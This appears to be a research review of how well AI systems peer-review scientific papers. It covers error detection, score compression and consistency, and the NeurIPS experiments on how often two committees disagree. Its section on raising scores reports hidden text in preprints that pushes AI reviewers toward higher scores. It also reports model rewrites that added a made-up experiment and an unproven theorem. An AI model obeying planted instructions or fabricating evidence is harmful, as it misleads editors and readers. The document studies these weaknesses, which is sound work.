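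In 320 written comments, the most frequent complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Commenters also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, misread equations and tables, and a shallow grasp of the research area. Such a reviewer might check every number in a paper on defending models against an attack without realising that attackers stopped using it a year ago.

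### Claude against well-paid reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest claim for AI reviews. The study used 124 manuscripts that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on papers before they go to a journal. The 134 human reviews were probably much better than most conference reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

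Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice. In one condition, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had a custom prompt and web access, and ran about 12 searches per review. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews and favored the AI reviews by wide margins on every criterion. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

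An AI judge might favor machine-written text, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether this explained its preference for the AI reviews. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and asked former editors of major journals to judge a sample of pairs without knowing which review was which. The editors also preferred the AI reviews.

Rewriting a review changes its style but not the points it makes. Claude and GPT-5.5 may detect and miss the same kinds of problem. If a human reviewer spots a subtle flaw that GPT-5.5 can't detect, GPT-5.5 will give no credit for it and might count it as a mistake. The editors can partly check for this, but they would have to study a manuscript closely to recognise such a flaw.

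The task also favoured LLM reviewers because they can comment on many topics without tiring. RapidPeer asks for comprehensive, constructive comments and tells reviewers not to concentrate on whether the paper meets a journal's standard. GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews on a list of topics it had drawn up for each paper. A human reviewer who spent two pages explaining why the central result was wrong could lose on most of those topics, even though that might be the most valuable review for an editor.

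Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite two at medical journals. In one, human reports on 119 *BMJ Open* articles made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that AI reviewers raised more incorrect points than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, though their correct points were more often significant and well supported. That study probably used older models, and it compared them with the best human reviewer available, so it could be consistent with King and Worthington's lower error rate. But it had experts judge each point, which is more trustworthy than having a model do it.

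Applying the result to AI safety research requires some guesswork. RapidPeer grew out of a social science institute, and its manuscripts include statistical studies, formal models and purely qualitative work. The AI's advantage could be larger at ICML, because a conference reviewer with five papers and a deadline writes weaker reviews than a well-paid expert with one paper. But a safety paper may depend on code, long appendices and unwritten knowledge about how models behave in tests, and King and Worthington's results don't show how well Claude would handle those.

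### Why a popular review may be a bad one

Surveys and head-to-head judgements measure perceived quality, which can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The clearest evidence is the NeurIPS 2022 experiment with padded reviews. According to Shah's slides from the NeurIPS session, evaluators gave the original reviews an average of 3.73 out of 7 and the padded ones 4.29. They also rated the padded reviews 0.83 points higher for coverage, on a five-point scale, although the padding covered nothing new. AI reviews tend to be long, so some of their advantage in ratings probably comes from their length.

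A reader usually can't tell an accurate criticism from one that only sounds right without redoing the reviewer's work. Suppose a review objects that a safety benchmark has too few test cases to support its conclusion. To check this, the area chair has to find the number of cases and calculate the margin of error. Most will accept a confident, well-written objection, or leave it to the authors to refute. Researchers can test reviews without relying on impressions by adding known errors to a paper.

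### How many planted errors people find

Human reviewers set a low standard for finding errors. In an experiment at a leading machine learning conference, Shah made three variants of a paper, each with one major error in a main contribution, and collected 79 reviews through the normal review process. Kim and colleagues note that only one of the 79 reviews identified an inserted error. GPT-4, now a very old model, consistently found one of the three errors, sometimes found another when directed towards it, and never found the third. All the variants came from one paper, which might have been unusually hard to check.

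*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises larger trials run by medical journals. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. In another, 203 reviewers caught an average of about three of ten major errors, and 68% missed that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. In a third, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine. So a human reviewer is likely to miss most of the serious errors in a paper, and this is probably true of safety papers too.

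### How many planted errors models find

To test the AAAI system, Biswas built a benchmark called SPECS, after the initials of the five stages. A model edited the source files of papers from the previous year's conference to produce 783 altered papers, each with one added weakness, for example in how it framed its problem or in its mathematics. The AAAI system and the same kind of model with a single prompt each reviewed every altered paper. Another model then judged whether each review explicitly identified the added weakness. The method resembles that of *FLAWS* (2025), an earlier benchmark limited to technical errors.

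| Type of weakness | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full AAAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Significance was the weakest area for both, which agrees with the complaints in the survey. Part of the problem was in the write-up, since the stage devoted to significance found 53% of these weaknesses but the final review mentioned only 45%. No human reviewers took the test, so it can't support the survey respondents' belief that AI reviews are better than human ones at finding technical errors.

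For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, and the commercial service Reviewer3 found 30. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that beat the well-paid reviewers in King and Worthington's study, found 52. So a review can read better than an expert's and still miss about half the errors, though the expert might have missed more.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, of which 71 were correct findings. Many of the others may be valid criticisms of the original papers, but someone would have to check them all. Litvak also used a model to match comments to errors and only spot-checked the results.

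Pooling every system's comments raised the total to 93 errors. Models from different companies evidently miss different errors, so reviewers who use different models should together catch more than reviewers who all use ChatGPT. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a psychology paper's statement that it reported all measures and excluded participants, and no system produced a comment about whether anything had been left out. A safety paper could have a similar gap if its authors tried twenty versions of a test and described only the one that worked.

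Teo and colleagues focused on contradictions. They had a model map the claims and evidence in 257 AI papers, then replace one passage at a time with a statement that contradicted the rest of the paper. Their own system found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a main claim, about four times as many as the next best system. All the systems tended to do worse on passages further from the main claims, so they missed trivial errors more often than serious ones.

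But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of these contradictions did not fit the surrounding text. Teo and colleagues therefore also tested the systems on real papers whose authors had withdrawn them because of an error. Their system identified the stated error in only 16% of cases, or 26% counting similar criticisms. For instance, one author had withdrawn a paper over a flaw in Lemma 9, and the review said the paper had not convincingly established Lemma 9. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, which may be harder for a system designed for machine learning papers.

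Two other tests found low detection rates, even for planted errors. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system mentioned the planted error in 27% of 115 papers. It recorded some of the other errors in its working notes but left them out of the review. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on 145 errors planted in ICLR 2026 submissions, and they found 12.1%. When these models reviewed papers without seeing the figures, half of their reviews described the figures anyway.

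| Test | Material | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Shah's experiment, human reviewers | Three variants of one machine learning paper | 1 of 79 reviews identified a flaw |
| Three medical trials, human reviewers | 8 to 10 errors per manuscript | 25% to about 33% |
| Biswas | 783 altered AAAI papers | 43% with one prompt, 64% with the full system |
| Litvak | 100 errors in 10 psychology papers | 30% to 71%, or 93% pooled |
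| Teo and colleagues | Contradictions of main claims in AI papers | Over 70% for the best system |
| Teo and colleagues | Real errors in withdrawn papers | 16% to 26% for the best system |
| *ProReviewer* | 115 papers with one error each | 15% to 27% |
| *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* | 145 errors in 55 ICLR submissions | 12.1%, or 22.2% when told to verify |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows, because the errors differ in difficulty and the tests differ in what counts as finding one. The table therefore doesn't show that models find twice as many errors as people. A fair comparison needs both to review the same papers. *PRISM* (2026) comes closer to this and reports that one LLM system identified 64% of critical flaws and human reviewers 31%. Every reviewer, human or model, sometimes alleged flaws that didn't exist, but these false allegations all concerned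 minor flaws.

The evidence suggests that a good system using a recent model catches at least as many checkable errors as a typical human reviewer, and probably more. None of the tests reports results for safety papers separately. A contradiction between two numbers should be as easy to find in a safety paper as in any other, but planted-error benchmarks contain few problems of validity, such as a test of deception that doesn't really measure deception.

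### A purpose-built system and a pasted answer

These results don't transfer directly to the reviews that people secretly generate with LLMs. A conference that builds a review system can choose a strong model, have it read the paper several times and give it tools. A reviewer rushing to meet a deadline is more likely to upload the PDF to whichever chatbot they already use and paste in the answer.

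Several of the tests suggest how much the prompt and the design of the review system affect detection. The AAAI system found 64% of the planted weaknesses, while a single prompt found 43%. In the test of two open models, adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the paper's content raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. Teo and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the system's design by putting the Claude model they used into an older review system built around GPT. Detection improved considerably, and it improved by another large amount with their own design, which reads the paper in three passes.

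Paying for a specialised service doesn't guarantee a better review. Refine.ink, which costs about $50 per paper, found 57 of Litvak's errors, fewer than GPT-5.5 found for 30 cents, although it caught some that the general models missed. Reviewing systems also vary in accuracy. On its developers' own benchmark, CMU's reviewing system was correct in 95.5% of its criticisms, compared with 59.8% and 57.6% for two rival systems. It also made fewer criticisms per paper, 4.7 compared with 11.1 and 18.6, so its accuracy may come partly from leaving out doubtful ones.

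A careful reviewer who has read the paper could do the same filtering by hand, deleting a chatbot's wrong objections, keeping the good ones and adding a concern about novelty that it missed. The resulting review may be better than either could produce alone. A hurried reviewer skips this step, so the authors receive false objections along with true ones, all presented as a human expert's judgment. Nobody seems to have measured the share of planted errors caught by LLM-generated reviews that people actually submitted.

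The planned Alignment journal's organisers think LLMs are good at finding small mistakes that an expert can quickly check, but still limited on questions that require understanding a whole paper. They would let reviewers use any AI tools they like if they disclose it. They might also commission an AI report on each paper, but reviewers would see it only after submitting their own first report, so that it could not anchor their opinion.

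## Testing the scores that language models give

Researchers have tested the scores that models give, rather than their comments, by having models review papers from scratch. This way, they know that each score came from the model and that no human reviewer changed it before submitting it.

### Scores bunched in the middle

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Nearly all of its scores fell between 6 and 7 on the 10-point scale, whether human reviewers had thought the paper weak or strong. This severe rating compression made the model generous to weak papers. GPT-4o scored human-written papers 1.6 points higher than people did, and 0.7 points higher in a separate sample of accepted papers. The LLM-assisted reviews that people submitted to ICLR scored papers only about a quarter of a point higher than human reviews did, so most reviewers who used a model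 probably did not copy scores like these.

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and is now old. Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5 because it might have been trained on the papers' real reviews. Later models separate accepted papers from rejected ones better. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study of 300 ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave accepted papers a median of 6 and rejected ones a median of 4, the same as the human medians. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored both groups higher, with medians of 8 and 6.

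The models' scores were still somewhat compressed. None of the three models ever gave a 0 or a 10, and none gave significantly higher scores to the papers that ICLR chose for talks than to those it chose for posters. Human scores were significantly higher for talks, with a median of 6.5 compared with 5.33 for posters. But this comparison favors the human scores. Each is an average of several reviews, which makes it finer-grained and less noisy than one model's score, and ICLR used those same reviews to choose the talks.

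The newest models are not clearly better. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models released in 2026 review 24 submissions to ICLR 2027, which scores papers from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of the 24 papers a 2. Guo also used papers that had won awards at major conferences, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of the 20 it did not recognise.

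### Whether the scores rank papers correctly

A model that rates nearly every paper a 2 may still help show which papers are better. Guo asked each model to rate each paper and estimate its percentile among all submissions, then compared both numbers with ICLR's decisions on 40 papers from 2026. Guo again used the AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means a perfect separation of accepted from rejected papers.

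| Model | AUC from ratings | AUC from percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The two GPT models' ratings predicted decisions no better than chance, but their percentiles were clearly informative. Compression of the ratings had hidden much of what these models could detect. Baumann and colleagues found an AUC of 0.710 for the AI-generated reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, compared with 0.822 for human ones. The reviewing form allowed only a few scores, so the same models might have predicted decisions better if reviewers had asked them for a ranking.

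Tests on papers with known decisions can also overstate how well a model reviews if it remembers the papers. When Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 such papers, it recognised 28 and named the correct first author in all 27 cases where it gave a name. The older Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 papers that it reported recognising while reviewing, compared with about five expected from its usual rates. The two GPT models recognised none of the 60 titles, so memory probably doesn't explain their results.

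Papers still under review avoid this problem. For ICLR 2027 submissions with three human reviews, Guo picked one reviewer at random and compared how well the model and that reviewer agreed with the average score of the other two. Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles had a rank correlation of 0.44 with that average, compared with 0.23 for the human reviewer (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation). On a slightly larger set of papers, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.31 and GPT-6 Astra 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the human reviewer.

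The 95% intervals for all three differences just include zero, so the models' advantage isn't certain. Some of the "human" reviews were presumably also LLM-generated, which could make the models seem to agree with people more than they do. Even so, these results are fairly good evidence that a current model ranks papers about as well as an additional reviewer would, measured by agreement with other reviewers.

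### Running the same review again

The same model can give the same paper different scores on different runs. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland measured this in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026) by having models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. Voss's *56.5% Score Drift* (2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for only about a third. The word "drift" in Voss's headline is misleading, since 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores did not change.

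Requiring ten runs to give identical scores is a strict test. Suppose a model gives each paper its usual score with probability q, independently on every run. The chance that all ten runs produce that score is q¹⁰, and q¹⁰ = 0.565 gives q ≈ 0.94. A model could therefore give the usual score about 94% of the time and still pass the test for only 56.5% of papers. Some papers probably get the same score every time, while others are borderline between two scores. All ten scores stayed within one point of each other for between 91.5% and 100% of papers. Two human reviewers of one paper often differ by more than that, so Voss seems too harsh in regarding even a one-point change between runs as a basic failure.

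Other models are much less consistent. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of repeated scores for the same paper was about 0.5 points on a 10-point scale for four of the models, including GPT-5.5, but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A conference could reduce this variation by averaging several runs. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average of ten independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 (1.24/√10).

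Averaging removes only the random part of the error. If a model gives a flawed monitoring paper a 7 every time because it fails to detect that the test data leaked into the training data, the average of ten runs is also 7. Measuring how often a model repeats its exact score also favors models that use a narrow range of scores, since a model that gave every paper a 6 would score 100%. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which used models to judge research by AI agents, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade across four runs to 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 57.7%. On some of the later decisions, GPT-6 Astra's runs agreed perfectly, partly because it failed every submission.

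### Changing the model

Scores change far more when a company replaces a model with a newer version. Guo gave 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Opus 5.5, from September. Opus 4.6 rated 62% of them a 3 or a 4, and Opus 5.5 rated 10% that highly. The change moved 95 papers from the accept side to the reject side and none the other way. On 60 papers, the share rated a 3 or a 4 fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Human reviewers gave a 3 or a 4 in about 24% of all initial reviews that year.

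To find the cause, Guo removed the scores and verdicts from the two Opus versions' reviews of 79 papers and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the remaining criticism without seeing the papers. It rated over a third of the older version's critiques on the accept side, but only 1% of the newer version's. After another model reworded the critiques neutrally, the newer version's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version's. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample of these weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older version's. Much of the new severity therefore seems to come from listing more flaws, most of them real. Every paper has flaws, though, so a longer list doesn't mean that a paper is worse than it was in February.

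The ranking was more stable than the ratings. On another 57 papers, the two versions' percentiles had a correlation of 0.73, even though the shares they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. After an upgrade, a conference that used a model to rank papers would see some changes in the ranking, whereas one that flagged every paper rated below 3 would start flagging most papers.

Models from different companies vary at least as much. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate 150 ICLR 2027 submissions on a scale from 0 to 10. Average ratings ranged from 3.95 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 8.43 for Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to answers instead of writing text. The strictest reviewer rated 7% of the papers at least a weak accept, and the most generous 99%. The reviewers also disagreed about which papers were better, with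 rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. The models did little or no reasoning before answering, which may have increased the disagreement.

Guo describes a prize-winning paper in which four models all found the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2. If reviewers let models set the scores, a paper's chances of acceptance depend partly on which chatbot its reviewers use.

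### How alike AI reviews are

Baumann and colleagues measured the similarity between reviews with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar wording and content get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

In one study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 ICLR 2026 papers. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. The gap was wider for the weaknesses and questions alone, at 0.84 for AI reviews and 0.66 for human reviews, so standard phrases in the summaries don't explain it. AI reviews of different papers were also alike. Claude's reviews contained the words "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers.

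Some of this similarity arose because the experiment gave both models the same prompt. In the reviews that people submitted to ICLR 2026, where prompts presumably varied, the difference was much smaller. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if Pangram had labelled them fully AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise. The difference was statistically significant in all 21 of ICLR's subject areas, including the one that contains safety papers. Embeddings also don't show whether two reviews make the same argument, because two reviewers can discuss the same experiment in similar words and reach opposite conclusions.

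GPT-5.1's and Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.49, far above the 0.14 between two humans' scores for the same papers. The correlation between AI and human scores was 0.15 overall and 0.26 for GPT-5.1 alone, so it was no weaker than the correlation between two humans. Baumann and colleagues nevertheless treat the weak overall correlation as a weakness of the AI reviewers.

The agreement between the models is more worrying. If they agreed only because both picked up the qualities that human reviewers respond to, the correlation between them should be about 0.26 × 0.12 ÷ 0.14 = 0.22, where 0.12 is Claude's correlation with the human scores. The actual correlation is more than twice that. The models must also share something that human reviewers don't, which could be a bias or a virtue, such as more attention to technical detail. Sixty papers are too few for a precise estimate, and the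 scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Raising the score without improving the research

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether authors could use a model to raise the scores that AI reviewers give their papers. They gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of it, and asked for a version that would score higher. The model ran no new experiments, and nobody checked the result. Each rewrite cost about $0.25. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale.

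Baumann and colleagues attribute the 0.45-point gain mainly to style, but they also found false evidence when they inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. One rewrite contained a made-up experiment with invented accuracy figures, and another contained a new theorem without a proof. The gain therefore combines the effects of better wording and false evidence, and the false evidence would be a much more serious problem in a safety paper. No human reviewers scored the rewritten papers, so some of the gain might also appear in human scores.

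Macharla Vasu and colleagues isolated the effect of wording more carefully. They told Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in a confident style and in a cautious one without changing the content. Six models then reviewed both versions, and each model gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one.

| Reviewing model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
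|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Confident wording changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's decision from reject to accept for about a fifth of the papers. Gemma and Qwen scored nearly every paper well above the acceptance threshold, so their decisions almost never changed. Gemini's decisions changed often in both directions, as expected given how much its scores vary between runs. A similar comparison of native-sounding and non-native-sounding English found no significant effect for any model.

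The confident versions were close to the originals, while the cautious ones had about nine times as many hedging words such as "may" and "appears". Most of the effect is therefore a penalty for heavy hedging. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. The rewording may also have changed the content, since "the monitor may detect sabotage" is a weaker claim than "the monitor detects sabotage", and a reviewer could reasonably value it less.

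A penalty for caution would be a bad incentive in safety research, where an overconfident claim can lead someone to rely on a method that doesn't work. Guo's results are more reassuring, because deleting the passages in which authors admitted limitations or negative results did not raise the scores of 21 papers. Models may give lower scores for constant hedging but not for a clear statement of what a method can't do.

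Honesty about AI use can lower a paper's ratings. ICLR 2027 requires authors to state how they used AI, and Leysen and colleagues changed only that statement in each of their 150 papers. Disclosing help with writing made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors checking each step, three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings. All six did when it said that AI had done all the work. Authors who expect an AI reviewer therefore have a reason to understate how much AI contributed.

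Hidden text, which ICML has used to catch reviewers, can also push a model towards a higher score, and some authors have put such text in their preprints. Most conferences forbid this and reject papers when they find it. Rewriting a paper to raise its score is harder to police because conferences generally allow authors to improve their prose with an LLM.

### Several models, better instructions and a better standard

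A conference could collect scores from several different models. This should reduce random variation and make the decision on a paper less dependent on one company's model. The low correlations that Leysen and colleagues found suggest that the models' errors are far from identical. Using several models is a weaker defence against manipulation. Confident wording helped with all six models in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, and Baumann and colleagues' rewrites, all by GPT models, also raised Claude's scores, though usually by less than they raised GPT reviewers' scores.

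Better instructions can correct scores that are too high or too low overall, but they seem to do little to improve how models rank papers. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) studied four models on 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers. Guo reports that adding guidance written for area chairs reduced the average gap between AI and human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20, while the rank correlation rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. Instructions also failed to make the two Opus versions agree. When Guo told both that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers, the older one gave accept-range scores to 92% of its sample and the newer one to 12%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues likewise found that changing the reviewing prompt did not remove the preference for confident wording.

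Defenders of AI reviewing also object that human scores and decisions are too unreliable to serve as the correct answer. The evidence largely supports them. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) estimated the reliability of scores at ICLR 2025, meaning the share of their variation that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers. It was 0.327 for one reviewer and 0.663 for the average of about four. Even a perfect judge of the qualities that reviewers agree on would therefore correlate with the average human score at only about √0.663 ≈ 0.81. The unreliability of human scores also makes any AI reviewer's measured accuracy too low.

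Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors are spread across people with different expertise and partly cancel out, while a bias in a widely used model affects every paper it reviews. This is a good argument against replacing a human panel with one model, but a weaker one against adding a model to the panel.

An unreliable standard also can't explain all the failures. The GPT models' ratings and percentiles were tested against the same ICLR decisions, but only the percentiles predicted them. Other failures are visible without knowing a paper's true quality, such as when its score changes because a company has updated its model or because the authors have deleted the word "may".

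## Studies in which two committees judged the same papers

Human reviewers often disagreed about papers long before they had language models. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge about a tenth of its submissions to measure how much this disagreement affects its decisions. The experiments show how often committees agreed before LLMs, but two committees can agree and both be wrong. This is more worrying now, because reviewers who use similar models may make the same mistakes.

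### The NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's program chairs. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers into two committees. Each committee reviewed all 170 papers under its own area chairs, and authors wrote a separate rebuttal to each committee. Four papers dropped out, and the committees made different decisions on 43 of the remaining 166, or 25.9%. Beforehand, Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%.

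The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. The program chairs told neither the reviewers nor the area chairs about the experiment, whereas in 2014 the area chairs had known which papers were duplicates.

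| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Chance that the other committee would reject an accepted paper | 49% | 51% |
| Chance that the other committee would accept a rejected paper | 17.5% | 14.9% |
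| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

If two committees each accepted 25% of papers at random, they would reach different decisions on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of papers. Real committees disagreed about a third less often, so they did better than a lottery, but they still disagreed on roughly a quarter of papers.

The disagreement rate is only 23% because both committees reject most papers and easily agree on many of those rejections. In 2021 the committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, with only 99 in common. If NeurIPS had rerun its review process with different reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. The 2014 share is similar but much less certain, because the two committees made only 87 acceptances between them.

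The 2021 disagreement rate of 23.0% also counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves these out and finds disagreement on 203 of the remaining 764 papers, or 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014. Authors mostly withdraw papers that are heading for rejection, so 23.0% is a fair estimate for all papers under review and 26.6% for those that reach a decision. Neither figure is evidence that decisions became noisier between 2014 and 2021, although submissions grew more than fivefold.

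### What the committees disagreed about

Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs in 2021 could mark a decision as one that might reasonably go the other way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting such cases as disagreements, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. They also showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, they thought the other committee had been right.

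In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not say how common this was, but the chairs rejected four papers, each accepted by one committee, for what they considered a fatal flaw. Papers normally go to only one committee, so each of these four would have had an even chance of going to the one that accepted it.

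The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only 3 were on both lists. They also rarely agreed about ethical concerns. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other's flagged 22, with 3 in common.

### How much individual reviewers agree

A committee's average score is more reliable than one reviewer's, because some of the individual errors cancel out. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate groups of k reviewers should have a correlation of

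R = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which can also be used to calculate r from the correlation between committees. From the 2021 correlation of 0.586, Huang calculates an r of about 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, which was probably typical, or 0.32 if it had three. Only about a quarter to a third of the variation in one reviewer's scores therefore reflects something an independent reviewer would also see in the paper.

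Reviewer agreement is also low outside machine learning. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are probably too high, because larger studies found less agreement, which suggests that small studies were more likely to be published if they found high agreement. Agreement did not differ significantly by discipline or by whether reviewers knew who the authors were.

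Choosing reviewers differently may not help much either. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders and found mostly small associations between disagreement and factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other.

Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from 2014 to estimate where the variation comes from. Their model splits each score into three parts:

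score = paper's quality + reviewer's general strictness + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The estimated variances are 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so about half of the variation in scores that remains after correcting for strictness comes from opinions that other reviewers do not share.

In Cortes and Lawrence's model, the half-and-half split implies a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers and 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75 between averages of three reviewers. They observed a correlation of 0.55 between committees, which they note is close to 0.50. But committee scores are averages, so the relevant prediction is 0.75, and the two committees agreed much less than the model predicts. Huang discusses a likely reason, which is that reviewers of the same paper read each other's comments and adjust their scores. A model fitted to the final scores counts the resulting agreement as a shared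 perception of quality, but a second committee has a separate discussion and may settle on a different view.

### No direct measurement since reviewers adopted LLMs

Nobody appears to have repeated the two-committee experiment since 2021. In October 2026, Huang still described the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements. The 2026 NeurIPS experiment compares individual reviewers with and without an LLM and does not give papers a second committee.

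Huang's own study estimates committee disagreement indirectly, through simulation. It uses the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much reviewers differ about the same paper. It then simulates two committees for each paper, applies a decision rule fitted to ICLR's real decisions and counts the disagreements. With four reviewers per committee, the simulated disagreement rate was 23.3% in 2023, 23.8% in 2024 and 24.2% in 2025, so it did not jump as LLM-assisted reviews became common.

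This is only weak reassurance. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9%, while the actual figure was 26.6%. The method also counts any error shared by all of a paper's reviewers as part of the paper's quality, so it cannot detect shared errors, which are the main problem that LLM reviews might cause.

Agreement between reviewers may have fallen more recently. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's initial rating and the average of the other two. That implies a correlation of about 0.15 between two individual reviewers, compared with about 0.25 implied by the initial scores at NeurIPS 2021. But the drop may have little to do with LLMs, because the two conferences use different scales and ICLR's new four-point scale gives reviewers less room to express small differences.

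### Agreement is not validity

The validity of a score is how well it measures what it should, such as whether the evidence supports a paper's claims. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), a study of how people judge the quality of reviews, notes that lazy evaluators who always give the middle score will be very consistent but useless.

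For 24 papers in the 2021 experiment, one committee unanimously wanted to accept the paper and the other unanimously wanted to reject it. Agreement within a committee therefore did not guarantee a valid judgment, though an area chair who saw only one set of reviews would have had good reason to feel confident in it.

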